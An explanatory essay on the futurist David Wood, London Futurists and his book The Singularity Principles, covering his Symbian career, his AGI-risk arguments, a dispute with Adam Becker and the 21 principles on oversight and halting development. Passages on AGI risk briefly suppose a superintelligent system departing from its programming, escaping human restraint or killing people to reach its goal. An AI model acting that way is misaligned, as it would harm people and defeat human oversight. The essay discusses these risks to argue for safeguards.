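# David Wood, the Singularity Principles and London Futurists on safe AGI

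## Who is David Wood, and what does London Futurists do?

David Wood is a British futurist who worked in mobile computing and smartphones for twenty-five years before turning full-time to the long-term effects of technology. He chairs London Futurists, a discussion group that has met since March 2008, and hosts its podcast with the writer Calum Chace. His main work on artificial intelligence is *The Singularity Principles* (2022), which sets out 21 recommendations for handling technologies that could do great good or great damage. He came to the subject from software engineering, not AI research, and he thinks that technical fixes alone will not deal with the danger and that organisations, incentives, laws and politics have to change as well.

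### AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity

Wood uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that matches or outperforms nearly every individual human across mental tasks. In the preface to the online edition of *The Singularity Principles*, published by his think tank Transpolitica, he describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that exceeds human capability in all fields of mental reasoning. In later writing he measures ASI against the collective ability of humanity. The preface defines the Singularity as the emergence of AGI and the transformation of human life that goes with it. Wood expects ASI to follow AGI quickly.

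The Singularity could be good or bad under that definition. Wood calls the good outcome "sustainable superabundance", a world in which technology gives everyone more than enough without ruining the environment. He calls the bad one "Catastrophic General Intelligence", for example in *An audacious singularity analogy* (2025).

He has had doubts about this vocabulary. In *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI* (2023), he proposed setting aside "AGI" and "ASI" in favour of terms that describe what a system could do to the world, such as "Potentially Catastrophic AI". A system could fit that description without matching people at every mental task. He still used "AGI" in the title of a post three years later.

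### From Psion to Symbian

Wood studied mathematics at Cambridge from 1978 to 1982 and philosophy of science there until 1986, according to The Org's profile *David Wood*. His London Futurists podcast biography mentions doctoral research in philosophy of science but no Cambridge doctorate; his DSc is from the University of Westminster. After Cambridge, he spent ten years at Psion, a London maker of pocket computers, and then ten at Symbian, according to CXM's *Global Futurists* (2020). At Psion he led the team that built the diary application for the Series 3a, a handheld organiser of the early 1990s. He kept his own diary on Psion machines for decades and later drew on it for much of the material in his history of Symbian.

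Symbian grew out of Psion. Wood recalls in *June 24th* (2018) that its announcement on 24 June 1998 surprised nearly all of Psion's staff. He sat on the new company's first operational board, and he and others call him a co-founder because of that early role. By 2004 he was Executive Vice President for Research, responsible for watching for disruptions that could destroy or lift the business.

Symbian made an operating system, the software that runs a device and supports its applications, and licensed it to competing phone makers. For years, its share of the smartphone market rarely fell below 60 per cent, according to The Register's review *Blockbuster book lays out the first 20 years of the Smartphone Wars* (2014). In *Evolving an Open Ecosystem*, an academic paper on the company, West and Wood (2014) count nearly 450 million Symbian phones between 2000 and 2010. Wood's usual figure of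 500 million includes phones up to 2012.

After the iPhone arrived in 2007, followed by Android, Symbian lost customers and developers. West and Wood trace Symbian's weakness to its dependence on the firms it sold to, above all Nokia, which limited its control over its own technology and market. The Register's review of Wood's 800-page book *Smartphones and Beyond* (2014) describes the engineering problems. Symbian delivered its software late for years. The code that fitted the system to particular hardware was immature or buggy, and manufacturers had to pay for slow, costly integration. Even when Symbian sped up, Nokia could not use the new releases because Nokia's half of the software was too hard to fit to them.

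Four of the "misses" that Wood listed in 2012 bear on the defeat: Symbian underrated the mobile web browser, let its platform split into incompatible versions, never offered a solution for CDMA (a radio standard common in the United States), and failed to merge with S60, Nokia's interface software. One alternative the book raises is that Symbian could have raised money from a wider group of shareholders and built the user interface itself. The Register observes that this would have made it look much more like Android. An article at INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, puts more of the blame on Nokia, which it describes as collapsing from within well before Apple or Google entered the market. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Symbian relied heavily on Nokia as a customer and was therefore exposed to Nokia's problems.

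Nokia bought Symbian in 2008 and moved the code to an open-source foundation, which failed. Wood left for the consultancy Accenture, where he led technology planning for its mobile business from 2010 to 2013.

### What he took from the failure

The Register's reviewer expected self-justification from a former executive and found almost none. But Wood's conclusions are less bleak than his evidence. In *Beyond ‘Smartphones and beyond’* (2014), on his blog dw2, he concedes to critics of techno-optimism that new technologies often take much longer than expected and arrive with weaker features. He adds that a single project often includes both success and failure, and that a sudden triumph usually follows years of faltering work by now-forgotten pioneers. His remedy is what he calls "the core smartphone skillset", meaning excellence in platforms, marketing and execution, which he expects to carry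 over to other fields. He lists artificial intelligence among them, between rejuvenation biotech and robotics, and gives it no special treatment.

In that post, Wood worries mostly that technologies will develop too slowly. The smartphone industry recovered from its early stumbles, but he fears that other technologies might fail before they get started, and that their benefits would be lost. He hopes they will meet human needs "quickly, safely, and fully", but safety is only one of those three aims. Although he later called for a halt to AI development, his first published lessons from Symbian were about getting technology released.

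A second lesson leads more directly to Wood's later position. In *A preview of Vital Foresight* (2021), he writes that his research job convinced him the management writer Peter Drucker was right that the major questions about technology are "not technical but human questions". He also came to see the upheaval in smartphones as a small preview of much larger ones. In *Smartphones to AGI*, the podcaster Matharu interviews him about lessons from the smartphone era for the AI era. Matharu heads the episode with Wood's advice to learn "not just faster, but better", which includes unlearning old habits.

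Wood's engineering background also shows where he does not mention Symbian. In *Bletchley Park* (2023), a post he wrote before the British government's AI Safety Summit, he points out that very clever software can still contain bugs, design blind spots and wrong settings. He argues that the leaders of big technology companies believe their own firms will never make gross errors like those behind Boeing's 737 Max and BP's Deepwater Horizon disasters, and concludes that voluntary self-monitoring of safety standards will not be enough.

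### London Futurists

London Futurists describes its mission as "serious analysis of radical scenarios for the disruptions ahead". Anyone may join. The group had about 3,400 members when Singularity Weblog profiled its chair, David Wood, in the mid-2010s in *Futurist David Wood on Transhumanism*. Membership has since passed 9,000, according to Infoshare's speaker biography *David Wood*. A typical meeting is much smaller. In January 2026, the group's events page listed 336 past events and showed between 21 and 32 sign-ups for each of the next four.

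For its first twelve years the group met mainly in person around London. It moved everything to Zoom when the Covid lockdown began in March 2020, and since then it has usually held free webinars on Saturday afternoons, with a speaker, one or more panellists, and questions that the audience submits and ranks by vote. London Futurists also runs evenings in a Fleet Street pub for up to 30 people, and text discussions on Discord that it calls "swarms". Some sessions have no speaker. In February 2026, for example, Wood and the futurist Matt O'Neill led an open conversation about what people must never hand over to AI. Suggestions included judgement, taste and responsibility for outcomes.

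London Futurists took up AI risk early. In January 2014 Wood scheduled an online panel on *Our Final Invention*, in which James Barrat argues that machines of human-level intelligence would have survival drives much like our own, and that their indifference to people could be fatal. The panel included Calum Chace and Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and later a major funder of AI safety work. In 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the group ran a series of open surveys on scenarios for the future of AI.

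Wood also moderates events for other organisations. In May 2024 he moderated an online event on global AI safety for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of threats to human survival. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gave the keynote, and the panel included Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and three journalists. Time ran out before most of the audience's questions could be asked, so Wood (2024) published all 88 of them, in order of votes, in *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions*.

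Judging by the list of questions, most of the audience took the danger as given and wanted to know who could do something about it. One questioner quoted Bengio's remark that "the world is too complicated to have hard guarantees" and asked how anyone could survive superintelligence without them. Another asked why a speaker was so confident that evaluations, the tests developers run on a model for dangerous abilities, are insufficient. A third pointed out that Bengio and his co-authors had just published a strongly worded paper in *Science* without calling for a global moratorium on AGI, and asked whether a moratorium was not the most prudent course. The question with the most votes was about the role of the United Nations, and most of the top ten concerned treaties, public opinion or how to build consensus. Skeptical questions ranked lower, such as how exactly AI would kill everyone and whether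 people who want a pause are just afraid for their jobs. Wood warns against reading much into the order, since people were voting while they listened.

The largest recent event was The Technoprogressive Opportunity, a free two-day conference at London South Bank University on 19 and 20 September 2026, which London Futurists hosted jointly with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Technoprogressives want radical technological improvement of human life, steered by democratic politics and shared widely. London Futurists' *The Technoprogressive Opportunity* puts attendance at 160. AI safety was a modest part of the programme. Mark Robinson of the Oxford Martin School spoke on a future international AI agency; Laiba Rehman of PauseAI UK on her path from would-be researcher to activist against extinction risk; and Didier Coeurnelle, a longevity campaigner, on defeating ageing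 and safeguarding AGI as twin challenges. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson covered the race between AI companies. Most of the other fifteen talks dealt with economics, democracy and political organisation. The organisers' early call for speakers had suggested a theme on AI misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and how bad it could get, but no talk in the final programme had that title.

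### The podcast and Calum Chace

The London Futurists Podcast was running by December 2022, when Chace published a page about it, *Podcast on AI and related technologies*, on his own site (Chace, 2022). Chace studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and spent thirty years in journalism and business before he turned to writing and speaking full-time. His books include *Surviving AI*, about superintelligence, and *The Economic Singularity*, about the future of jobs. He also co-founded Conscium, a start-up that develops indicators of machine intelligence and works on neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain).

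Episodes last about half an hour, and Chace describes the style as "not confrontational", so the show is better for hearing guests explain their positions than for hearing those positions challenged. Chace calls the show weekly on his page, but episodes have become less frequent. Episode 122 appeared in October 2025, and episode 132 did not appear until the run-up to the September 2026 conference.

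In the October 2025 episode, Craig Kaplan, a former IBM scientist, proposed making the first superintelligence safe by building it as a community of many AIs and humans rather than a single system. Kaplan had earlier founded PredictWallStreet, a company that pooled ordinary investors' forecasts for hedge funds, and his proposal similarly relies on the judgment of many participants. London Futurists reports that he wants to reduce "P(Doom)", the probability of catastrophe, and increase "P(Zoom)". In another episode, the hosts joined the technologist Peter Scott as equals in a three-way discussion of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), AI safety and boycotts of AI. The episode's reading list includes items on attacks on AI agents that need no click by the victim and on a protest against Google DeepMind over a broken safety promise.

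About seven of 25 episodes that London Futurists lists up to October 2025 deal with AI safety or human extinction. Guests included Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who discussed the gap between what an AI understands and what motivates it, and Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, who discussed a conditional AI safety treaty. The other episodes cover subjects such as hydrogen cars, cold fusion and the preservation of brains after death.

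### Other posts

Wood holds several other positions, some of which give him a stake in the arguments he makes. He is part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity (LEV) Foundation, which seeks to extend healthy life and whose president is the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. In *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), Wood argues that funding experiments on rejuvenating middle-aged mice is one way to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. The experiments are the foundation's own, so his argument is also a fundraising appeal, though it may still be sound.

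Wood also advises SingularityNET, a network that aims to build beneficial AGI in a decentralised way, even though he wants to restrain the technology. The podcast biography lists him as Foresight Advisor, while The Org lists him as a board director. He sharpened some of his recent views at a SingularityNET summit on beneficial AGI in Istanbul in 2025.

He also sits on the board of the IEET and runs his own consultancy and publisher, Delta Wisdom. He co-chairs the British branch of the Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, as Di Berardo (2022) confirms in *The Singularity Principles* on the network's site. In October 2026, Wood's *AGI and Social Coherence* publicised the network's survey on how to make AGI strengthen rather than weaken social coherence by 2035. A month later, in *Technoprog AI Safety*, he and his IEET colleague Rossi MacDermant (2026) discussed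 safer alternatives to the way frontier laboratories develop AI.

### Vital Foresight

The Singularity Principles began as the end of a much longer book, *Vital Foresight: The Case for Active Transhumanism*, published in June 2021 with 17 chapters, 642 pages and 942 endnotes. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use reason and technology to rise to higher physical, mental and social levels. Friends advised Wood to keep the word off the cover because they thought it was toxic. He used it anyway, but he explains on dw2 that he delayed the full discussion until chapter 11 so that readers would see transhumanism as an answer to problems they already recognised.

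Wood's *Vital Foresight* (2021) identifies eleven "landmines", problems that could do extensive damage to civilisation. Its contents page lists people left behind by change, weapons of mass destruction, hazards from biotechnology and from information technology, financial and environmental instability, threats to democracy and to reason, "cancers within society", divided nations and unequal ageing. AI falls under the hazards of information technology rather than being a separate landmine. The book also covers AI in a chapter on failed forecasts and in a survey of fifteen ways AI could change within five to ten years, before it reaches AGI.

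Wood's transhumanism is "active" mainly because of its politics. Transhumanists have traditionally hoped for very long lives, very high intelligence and very great happiness. *Twenty key themes in Vital Foresight* (2021) adds "superdemocracy" and "supernarrative" to these aims, and proposes thirteen core values to counter attitudes within the movement that Wood thinks rightly attract criticism. The movement is small, and Wood's own friends found its name embarrassing, but he asks a great deal of it. The book's central forecast is that technological change will bring either global destruction or sustainable superabundance, depending on whether transhumanist vision, politics and education advance in time.

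The book's reception gives little help in judging its case. *Vitality of Intelligence in New Book on Active Transhumanism* (Solez, 2022) calls it "a pleasure to read from beginning to end", but Solez had already endorsed the book, and the review appeared in the journal of the IEET.

Wood discusses AGI in full only in chapter 17, "Singularity". He explains why he calls himself a singularitarian, describes the "Singularity Shadow" of bad attitudes that he thinks discredit the subject, and sets out the 21 principles for the first time. The chapter also covers the risks of sending signals to alien civilisations and the idea that the universe is a simulation someone might switch off. Within a year he had decided that the principles should have their own short book.

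## Why does Wood think the risk from AGI is misjudged?

Before presenting his principles, Wood spends several chapters of *The Singularity Principles* explaining why so few people take AGI seriously. He thinks enthusiasts have made bad claims about it and critics have persuaded themselves to ignore it. In making both complaints, he assumes a set of views about AGI that he calls the Singularitarian Stance.

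### The Singularitarian Stance

In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood argues that AGI is possible because the brain works by physical laws, perhaps including some that nobody yet understands. As researchers learn more about the brain, they can reproduce more of what it does in artificial systems. People used to insist that machines could never show creativity or intuition, but he hears this much less often now. He has some sympathy for critics who find general intelligence baffling, but he objects to those who conclude that no solution exists because they cannot imagine one. He compares them to an audience that cannot work out a conjuring trick and decides that the magician has real powers. His argument supports the claim that AGI is possible in principle, but leaves open how much it would cost and when it would arrive.

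Wood uses the history of flight to argue that a breakthrough in AI could compress a century of expected progress into a decade. In 1902 the physicist Lord Kelvin told a newspaper that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever be a practical success. The Wright brothers flew before large crowds in 1908, Louis Blériot crossed the Channel within a year, Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic within another ten years, and Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon in 1969. The example shows that eminent sceptics can be badly wrong, but not how often breakthroughs lead to such rapid progress, because Wood chose it knowing how it ended.

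Wood also expects whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive lead. He notes that humans already control the fate of other species, and that strong software platforms drive weaker rivals out of business. The first company to build AGI might become the richest and most powerful on Earth, and a military power that had it first could probably force the others to surrender, as atomic bombs forced Japan to. Wood grants that weaker powers can sometimes combine to restrain the strongest. His nuclear comparison is shaky, since the United States had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and did not make the Soviet Union surrender. A self-improving AGI might give a larger advantage than the bomb did, but Wood's claim would then depend on how quickly the AGI could improve.

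Wood doubts that people could control AGI partly because the inventors of simpler technologies failed to foresee their effects, such as microplastics from plastic and nuclear winter from nuclear weapons. He adds that a system much more intelligent than its makers might depart from its programming, as humans have departed from the instincts that evolution gave them. It would not need to be conscious or malicious to do harm, just as builders can destroy an ant colony to make room for a shopping mall without disliking ants. He does not expect people to be able to restrain a system that can out-think them, so he wants them to act before one exists.

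Some optimists reply that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely ethical. Wood gives four reasons for doubt:

- Intelligent people are not reliably good, as politics, crime, academia and business all show.
- An AGI might arrive at an ethics that humans would reject, and decide that painlessly killing large numbers of them was the best way to its goal.
- A perfect AGI might protect people, but the one that engineers actually build could have defects.
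- Developers might prevent the machine from refusing a harmful instruction, as a guard against hackers or because they were in a hurry.

In the last case, the danger would come from an obedient machine and its owners. Wood said much more about owners in 2025. None of this makes disaster certain, and he thinks a well-designed AGI could be hugely beneficial.

### The seven parts of the Singularity Shadow

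Wood considers the Stance sensible, but only a small minority hold it. He attributes this mainly to what he calls the Singularity Shadow, a set of seven mistaken attitudes that he describes in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*.

"Timescale determinism" is the confident prediction that AGI will arrive by a particular date, such as 2045. Wood compares it to the Bible scholars who expected the rapture in 1843. Some forecasters get their dates by extending Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He objects that this growth has been slowing, that faster hardware cannot make up for the wrong software, and that a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse could set research back. He thinks forecasters should give a range of dates with probabilities. "Outcome determinism" is certainty that the Singularity will go well, or that it will go badly. Wood argues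 that people can still steer the result if they watch for trouble and respond to it.

"Hyping" means overselling particular methods, companies or people as the route to AGI, for money or recognition. It wastes investment and makes observers distrust the whole field. Wood asks for scientific standards of evidence and an open mind about which methods will work. "Term overloading" means using "Singularity" for several different ideas, including exponential acceleration, humans transcending biology and machines becoming conscious. Wood would reserve the word for the emergence of entities far more intelligent than present-day humans.

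Wood thinks "risk complacency" is common among people who want AGI soon enough to cure the diseases of ageing before they die, and who therefore dismiss warnings of catastrophe. He wants as many informed people as possible to discuss the risks honestly. "Anti-regulation fundamentalism" is the belief that governments must never pass rules that might slow AI down. Wood admits that politicians often regulate badly, but he cites safer cars, the end of leaded petrol, the ban on ozone-destroying CFCs and the pasteurising of milk as successes. He adds that nobody would let nuclear operators dump waste as they pleased just because regulating them is hard. He thinks governments and developers should put as much work into the rules as into the technology.

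"Preoccupation" is the view that nearer problems hardly matter compared with superintelligence, and that superintelligence will solve them anyway. Wood answers that runaway climate change or weapons of mass destruction could destroy society before anyone builds AGI. They could also leave society so dysfunctional that it builds a flawed AGI, or kill millions of people without doing either. He wants people to work on near-term and longer-term problems at the same time.

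According to Wood, the Shadow does harm in two ways. Enthusiasts inside it make claims that are too optimistic, too precise or too vague, and critics outside it who notice these faults wrongly conclude that the whole subject is equally unsound. Wood uses this to explain why some professors of AI and corporate heads of AI make statements about AGI that he considers "full of errors".

### Timelines and urgency

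In the same chapter, Wood puts the chance of AGI at around 10 per cent by 2030 and around 50 per cent by 2050. He does not derive these figures, but in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* he explains why nobody can be much more precise. Suppose AI lacks seven human abilities and researchers have a credible idea for supplying one of them. Their work might fall short, supply only that ability, or supply several at once because the abilities were less separate than they had seemed. Since nobody can tell in advance which will happen, Wood thinks it is a mistake to insist that AGI cannot arrive before some date, such as 2030, or that it must arrive by some later date.

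Wood lists fifteen possible near-term improvements to AI, including synthetic training data, quantum computing and software that can distinguish causes from correlations. The fifteenth is to combine approaches. He counts sixteen basic ones, which make 120 pairs, and says that adding a third approach brings the total to "over five thousand". The number of pairs is right (16 × 15 ÷ 2), but sixteen approaches make only 560 sets of three. The error matters little, because the number of combinations doesn't show how many would work.

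Wood argues that this uncertainty makes action urgent. Early arrival is unlikely but possible, and changing powerful industries may take decades, as it has with climate change. The same precautions would help with other technologies, so the effort would not be wasted if AGI came late. He also warns of a fast take-off. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can design better machines would quickly leave humans behind. According to Wood, this requires only that some improvements remain possible and that the human brain is not the upper limit. Those assumptions are enough for machines to surpass people eventually, but not for it to happen within weeks or months, and Wood accepts that experiments with new hardware could slow progress.

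Wood's case for urgency does not depend on a fast take-off. If preparation takes twenty years, a 10 per cent chance of needing it within eight is a good reason to start now. Being unprepared might be fatal, whereas preparing too early mostly wastes some effort. Without that difference, uncertainty about timing would not justify urgency, since AGI could also come later than expected. The argument is therefore stronger for precautions that require little sacrifice than for measures with serious drawbacks.

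Wood has since written as though AGI were closer, in dw2's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (December 2025), which discusses the few people who will control "near-AGI systems", but he gives no new odds there. Measured progress since 2022 gives good reason to move estimates of AGI's arrival earlier. The independent evaluator METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

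METR's tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so this performance is some way short of AGI in Wood's sense. But Wood worries most about the point at which AI improves the design of further AI, and coding is a large part of that work. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Wood's 10 per cent estimate for 2030 now looks low.

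### The dispute with Adam Becker

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, thinks the whole prospect is a fantasy. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks the futures that technology billionaires promote. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) accused him of knocking down "strawmen" and encouraging disastrous complacency.

In the book's second chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Becker mainly criticises the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's evidence is a list of milestones in evolution and technology that seem to come ever faster. Becker replies that people know more about the recent past than the distant past, so the milestones on such a list will naturally cluster towards the present. Kurzweil's list also leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the railway.

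Becker adds that even real exponential trends end. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it grew eighteen-fold, and transistors are now approaching the size of atoms. He also argues that ability does not grow in proportion to computing power, citing researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in weather prediction, protein folding, chess and Go.

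Becker also argues that psychologists have not shown that general intelligence is a single measurable thing, and that the brain may be vastly more complex than Kurzweil estimates. If human-level intelligence needs something with the brain's power and its connections to a body, he concludes, AGI is "a long, long way off". He accepts that there are theoretical arguments that AGI could be built on existing kinds of computer, but says Kurzweil's claims seem "excessively confident".

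Becker is blunter outside the chapter. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that "the singularity's not coming" and that he does not think general intelligence is "a thing". In *Um, Yeah, We’re Not Colonizing Mars*, his summary of the book, he calls the case for superintelligence "specious reasoning" and expects AI to turn out neither as good nor as bad as the industry claims. Socrates (2025) quotes his complaint about "solving imaginary future problems while the world burns" in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, the interview that Wood cites. The chapter gives good grounds for saying that Kurzweil has not proved his case, but much weaker grounds for saying that AGI is not coming.

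Wood's strongest reply is that developers have built powerful AI systems without understanding or copying the brain, first with deep neural networks from 2012 and later with transformers (the design behind today's language models). The systems' abilities emerge from training. He says that what matters is whether a system can observe, predict, plan and learn from the results, however it does so. Becker's chapter makes its point about the brain conditionally, and Wood reports it as a flat claim. Still, Becker's point is reassuring only if the condition holds, and METR's results show that AI can do a good deal of skilled work without copying the brain. Wood's answer on general intelligence is also sound. A chimpanzee could have pointed out that humans do not beat chimpanzees on any single scale of ability, and humans would have taken over anyway.

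Wood does less well on exponential trends. He argues that the shape of the curve doesn't matter because AI can still improve through specialised chips, synthetic data, new architectures and step-by-step reasoning. He is right that discrediting Kurzweil's chart does not rule out AGI, and in 2022 he himself warned against forecasts based on Moore's law. But showing that AI can progress further does not show that it can progress far enough to reach AGI, and Wood does not address Becker's evidence on diminishing returns. The two men also draw opposite lessons from the history of flight. Wood presents it as a series of advances leading to the triumph of the Moon landing in July 1969, while Becker points out that more than a century of exponential gains in human speed stalled with the record set by the Apollo 10 crew two months earlier.

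Recent progress in AI rebuts Becker better than the review did. His chapter quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of stalled progress, might be just around the corner. METR's doubling times show that progress has continued instead. Becker could fairly respond that huge spending is sustaining the trend, as it once sustained Moore's law, and that this trend will end too, but it would have to end soon to support his view of AGI.

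Wood compares Becker to people who deny the danger of global warming because the forecasts disagree. In both cases, he says, not knowing where the tipping points are makes the danger worse. This is a good answer to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to relax. In the chapter on Kurzweil, though, Becker cites ignorance to challenge a confident prediction, as Wood does when he criticises timescale determinism. The comparison also favours Wood's side too much, because scientists have measured the warming and found abrupt shifts in the geological record, and there is no such record for AGI.

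Wood offers "three cheers" for Becker's argument that billionaires such as Marc Andreessen, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Sam Altman overrate themselves outside their own fields, are naive about settling other planets and dismiss their critics with moral certainty. He agrees that giving them more power would probably be very bad for most people. But unlike Becker, who expects their machines to disappoint, Wood fears what will happen if the machines work. Five months later, on dw2, he argued that the owners of near-AGI systems deserve as much attention as the problem of controlling the systems. He expects that once machines can do almost every job better than people, most people will have no economic value, and that owners who fear attack by one another will put their own security first. He blames the incentives more than the characters of the people involved.

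### Does the Shadow identify errors?

Becker's criticism of Kurzweil supports Wood's concept, because Becker found some of the same faults independently. He criticises Kurzweil for holding to a fixed date, for trusting that superintelligence will respect its "biological heritage", and for using language of inevitability that leaves no room for human choice. Wood would call these faults timescale and outcome determinism. Each label identifies a specific mistake that has a specific remedy. The labels can also count against Wood's allies, such as his podcast guest Nate Soares, because outcome determinism, read strictly, covers the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

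Complacency, fundamentalism and preoccupation are harder to identify. Someone who would accept a risk of catastrophe in return for earlier cures may understand the risk but weigh it differently from Wood. An opponent of regulation could answer Wood's list of successful rules with a list of failures. Wood may be right in both disputes, but he has to show this with evidence, and calling the other side complacent or fundamentalist does not help him do so.

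Wood's treatment of critics is the weakest part of his argument. He says so few people share the Stance mainly because the Shadow has confused the discussion or because critics have "wrongly convinced themselves" that they have good arguments. That leaves little room for a critic who has understood the case and found it weak. In a February 2023 post on dw2 he called dismissive opponents "AGI ostriches", and in the review he attributed Becker's popularity partly to readers' "psychological hunger" to scorn the rich. He reasonably objects in that review to dismissing Musk's views on AI because Musk is wrong about Mars, but he takes much the same shortcut when he explains readers' agreement with Becker by their resentment.

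In the ostrich post, Wood also wrote that the people who most needed to change were those who warn about AGI, himself included. They had tolerated the Shadow because its enthusiasts shared their belief that AGI was possible and might come soon. He wanted them to stop using the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips and start with dangers that already worry people, such as autonomous weapons and malware that its authors can no longer control. He thought it even more important to describe credible solutions, because he suspected that people deny a danger when they see no acceptable way to deal with it.

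## What do the 21 Singularity Principles require, and who would enforce them?

Wood published *The Singularity Principles* in July 2022, a year after trying out the principles in *Vital Foresight*. The paperback, from his own imprint, is a little over 50,000 words long. Wood (2022) explains in *Pre-publication review* that he had learned from other recent books on AI but thought their recommendations inadequate. He wanted rules that people could apply immediately to nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and "cognotech" (technology that alters the mind), and then to AGI as it approached. The early chapters describe the dangers, the middle chapters set out the principles, and the rest covers how to get people to follow them.

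In the preface, Wood warns readers not to expect a brilliant piece of mathematics or a new kind of chip to solve the problem. The headings in Transpolitica's *Extended table of contents* show that he also argues against relying on off switches, tripwires, confinement or hard-wired ethics. A safe design protects nobody if developers leave it out, and firms racing for a decisive lead have reasons to do so. In Transpolitica's *No easy solutions*, Wood adds that a sale can satisfy the vendor, the buyer and the user and still do terrible damage to everyone else. That is why he wants organisations, incentives, laws and politics to change too. But he goes too far when he calls the search for a technical fix "arguably" a distraction, because developers of neural networks cannot meet several of his principles without better technical methods.

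### The 21 principles

Transpolitica sorts the principles into four groups.

| Group | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and outcomes | Question desirability | Write down the outcomes you want, and compare several ways of reaching them, before choosing a technology |
| | Clarify externalities | Count the good and bad effects on people outside the project |
| | Require peer reviews | Have independent outsiders question the team's assumptions |
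| | Involve multiple perspectives | Include lawyers, economists and people of varied backgrounds among the reviewers |
| | Analyse the whole system | Consider how people, institutions, nature and other technologies may change at the same time |
| | Anticipate fat tails | Plan for extreme results that past data make look almost impossible |
| Design of solutions | Reject opacity | Be wary of systems whose workings nobody understands |
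| | Promote resilience | Prefer designs that absorb shocks and correct their own errors |
| | Promote verifiability | Prefer designs that people can check thoroughly before release |
| | Promote auditability | Build in real-time monitoring for use after release |
| | Clarify risks to users | Disclose known biases, weaknesses and security holes |
| | Clarify trade-offs | Show users where a design gives up one ideal for another, such as one notion of fairness for another |
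| Responsible development | Insist on accountability | Make developers legally answerable for cutting corners |
| | Penalise disinformation | Punish people who knowingly or recklessly mislead others about a technology |
| | Design for cooperation | Favour joint work on safety, open standards and open-source algorithms |
| | Analyse via simulations | Test products under stress in virtual environments |
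| | Maintain human oversight | Leave final decisions on serious matters to people |
| Evolution and enforcement | Build consensus regarding principles | Debate the principles widely and revise them where necessary |
| | Provide incentives to address omissions | Supply money, staff or training where developers fall short |
| | Halt development if principles are not upheld | Stop work when developers cannot meet a principle and cannot put that right |
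| | Consolidate progress via legal frameworks | Write the principles into law, with penalties |

Wood puts goals first because projects gather momentum. In Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes*, he describes teams that carry on because they feel loyal, fear for their careers or believe they are in a race. He wants outsiders to question such teams, though not necessarily to have a veto. A determined team could therefore hear every objection and still continue, unless someone used the halt rule in the fourth group.

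The principle "Anticipate fat tails" warns planners to expect more extreme results than the normal or bell curve implies. Many quantities follow this curve, with results clustered around an average. A daily measurement would then fall more than six standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) from the average less than once in a million years. But the curve applies only when many influences act independently. When hidden links make them move together, extreme results become far more common, and the distribution has "fat tails". In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs complained of 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row. Wood concludes that years of good results do not rule out ruin, and that planners should avoid monocultures, in which everything can go wrong at once.

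Some of the principles are hard to reconcile. Under "Design for cooperation", Wood suggests that governments should favour products whose algorithms any company may use without restriction. Nobody can recall an algorithm after publication, so this policy could make a later halt harder to enforce.

### Opacity, checking and the power to stop

The principle "Reject opacity" allows some systems that people cannot explain. In Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics*, Wood notes that Bayer introduced aspirin in 1897 and that nobody understood how it worked until 1971. He sees many deep neural networks the same way. They often give good results, but their makers do not know why, or when a hostile input will mislead them. Wood accepts such a system for a while as an "allowable weakness" if people monitor it and can correct its failures before they become ruinous, but not if a failure could escalate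 faster than anyone could intervene. Meanwhile, he wants developers to work on explaining their systems and to make sure the explanations describe what really happens inside.

Under "Promote verifiability", developers need to show before release that the specification covers what people want from the product, without dangerous gaps, and that the product behaves as specified. Wood does not accept "it seems to work" as a demonstration. Neural networks make both steps hard, because their behaviour comes from training and nobody writes most of it down in advance. Wood cannot be demanding complete proof, since one section of his book is titled "The impossibility of full verification", but in his account of the principle he does not say how much checking is enough.

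"Promote auditability" covers the period after release. Owners must be able to monitor a product in real time and receive prompt alarms when it departs from expected behaviour. Wood would reject any system that nobody can monitor, and he wants the law to punish owners who skip audits or fail to investigate alarms. He expects developers to plan for both kinds of checking from the start.

In Transpolitica's *Responsible development*, Wood notes that AI increasingly helps to design, build and test new technology. Under "Maintain human oversight", AI systems could recommend the next step and several independent AIs could review the recommendation, but a team of people would make the final decision on any serious or contentious matter. People would also practise making decisions without AI, to avoid depending on it. Wood's reason is that AI systems have limited general understanding "for the time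 being". That reason would no longer apply once AGI arrived, when oversight would matter most and human reviewers might be approving plans they could not follow.

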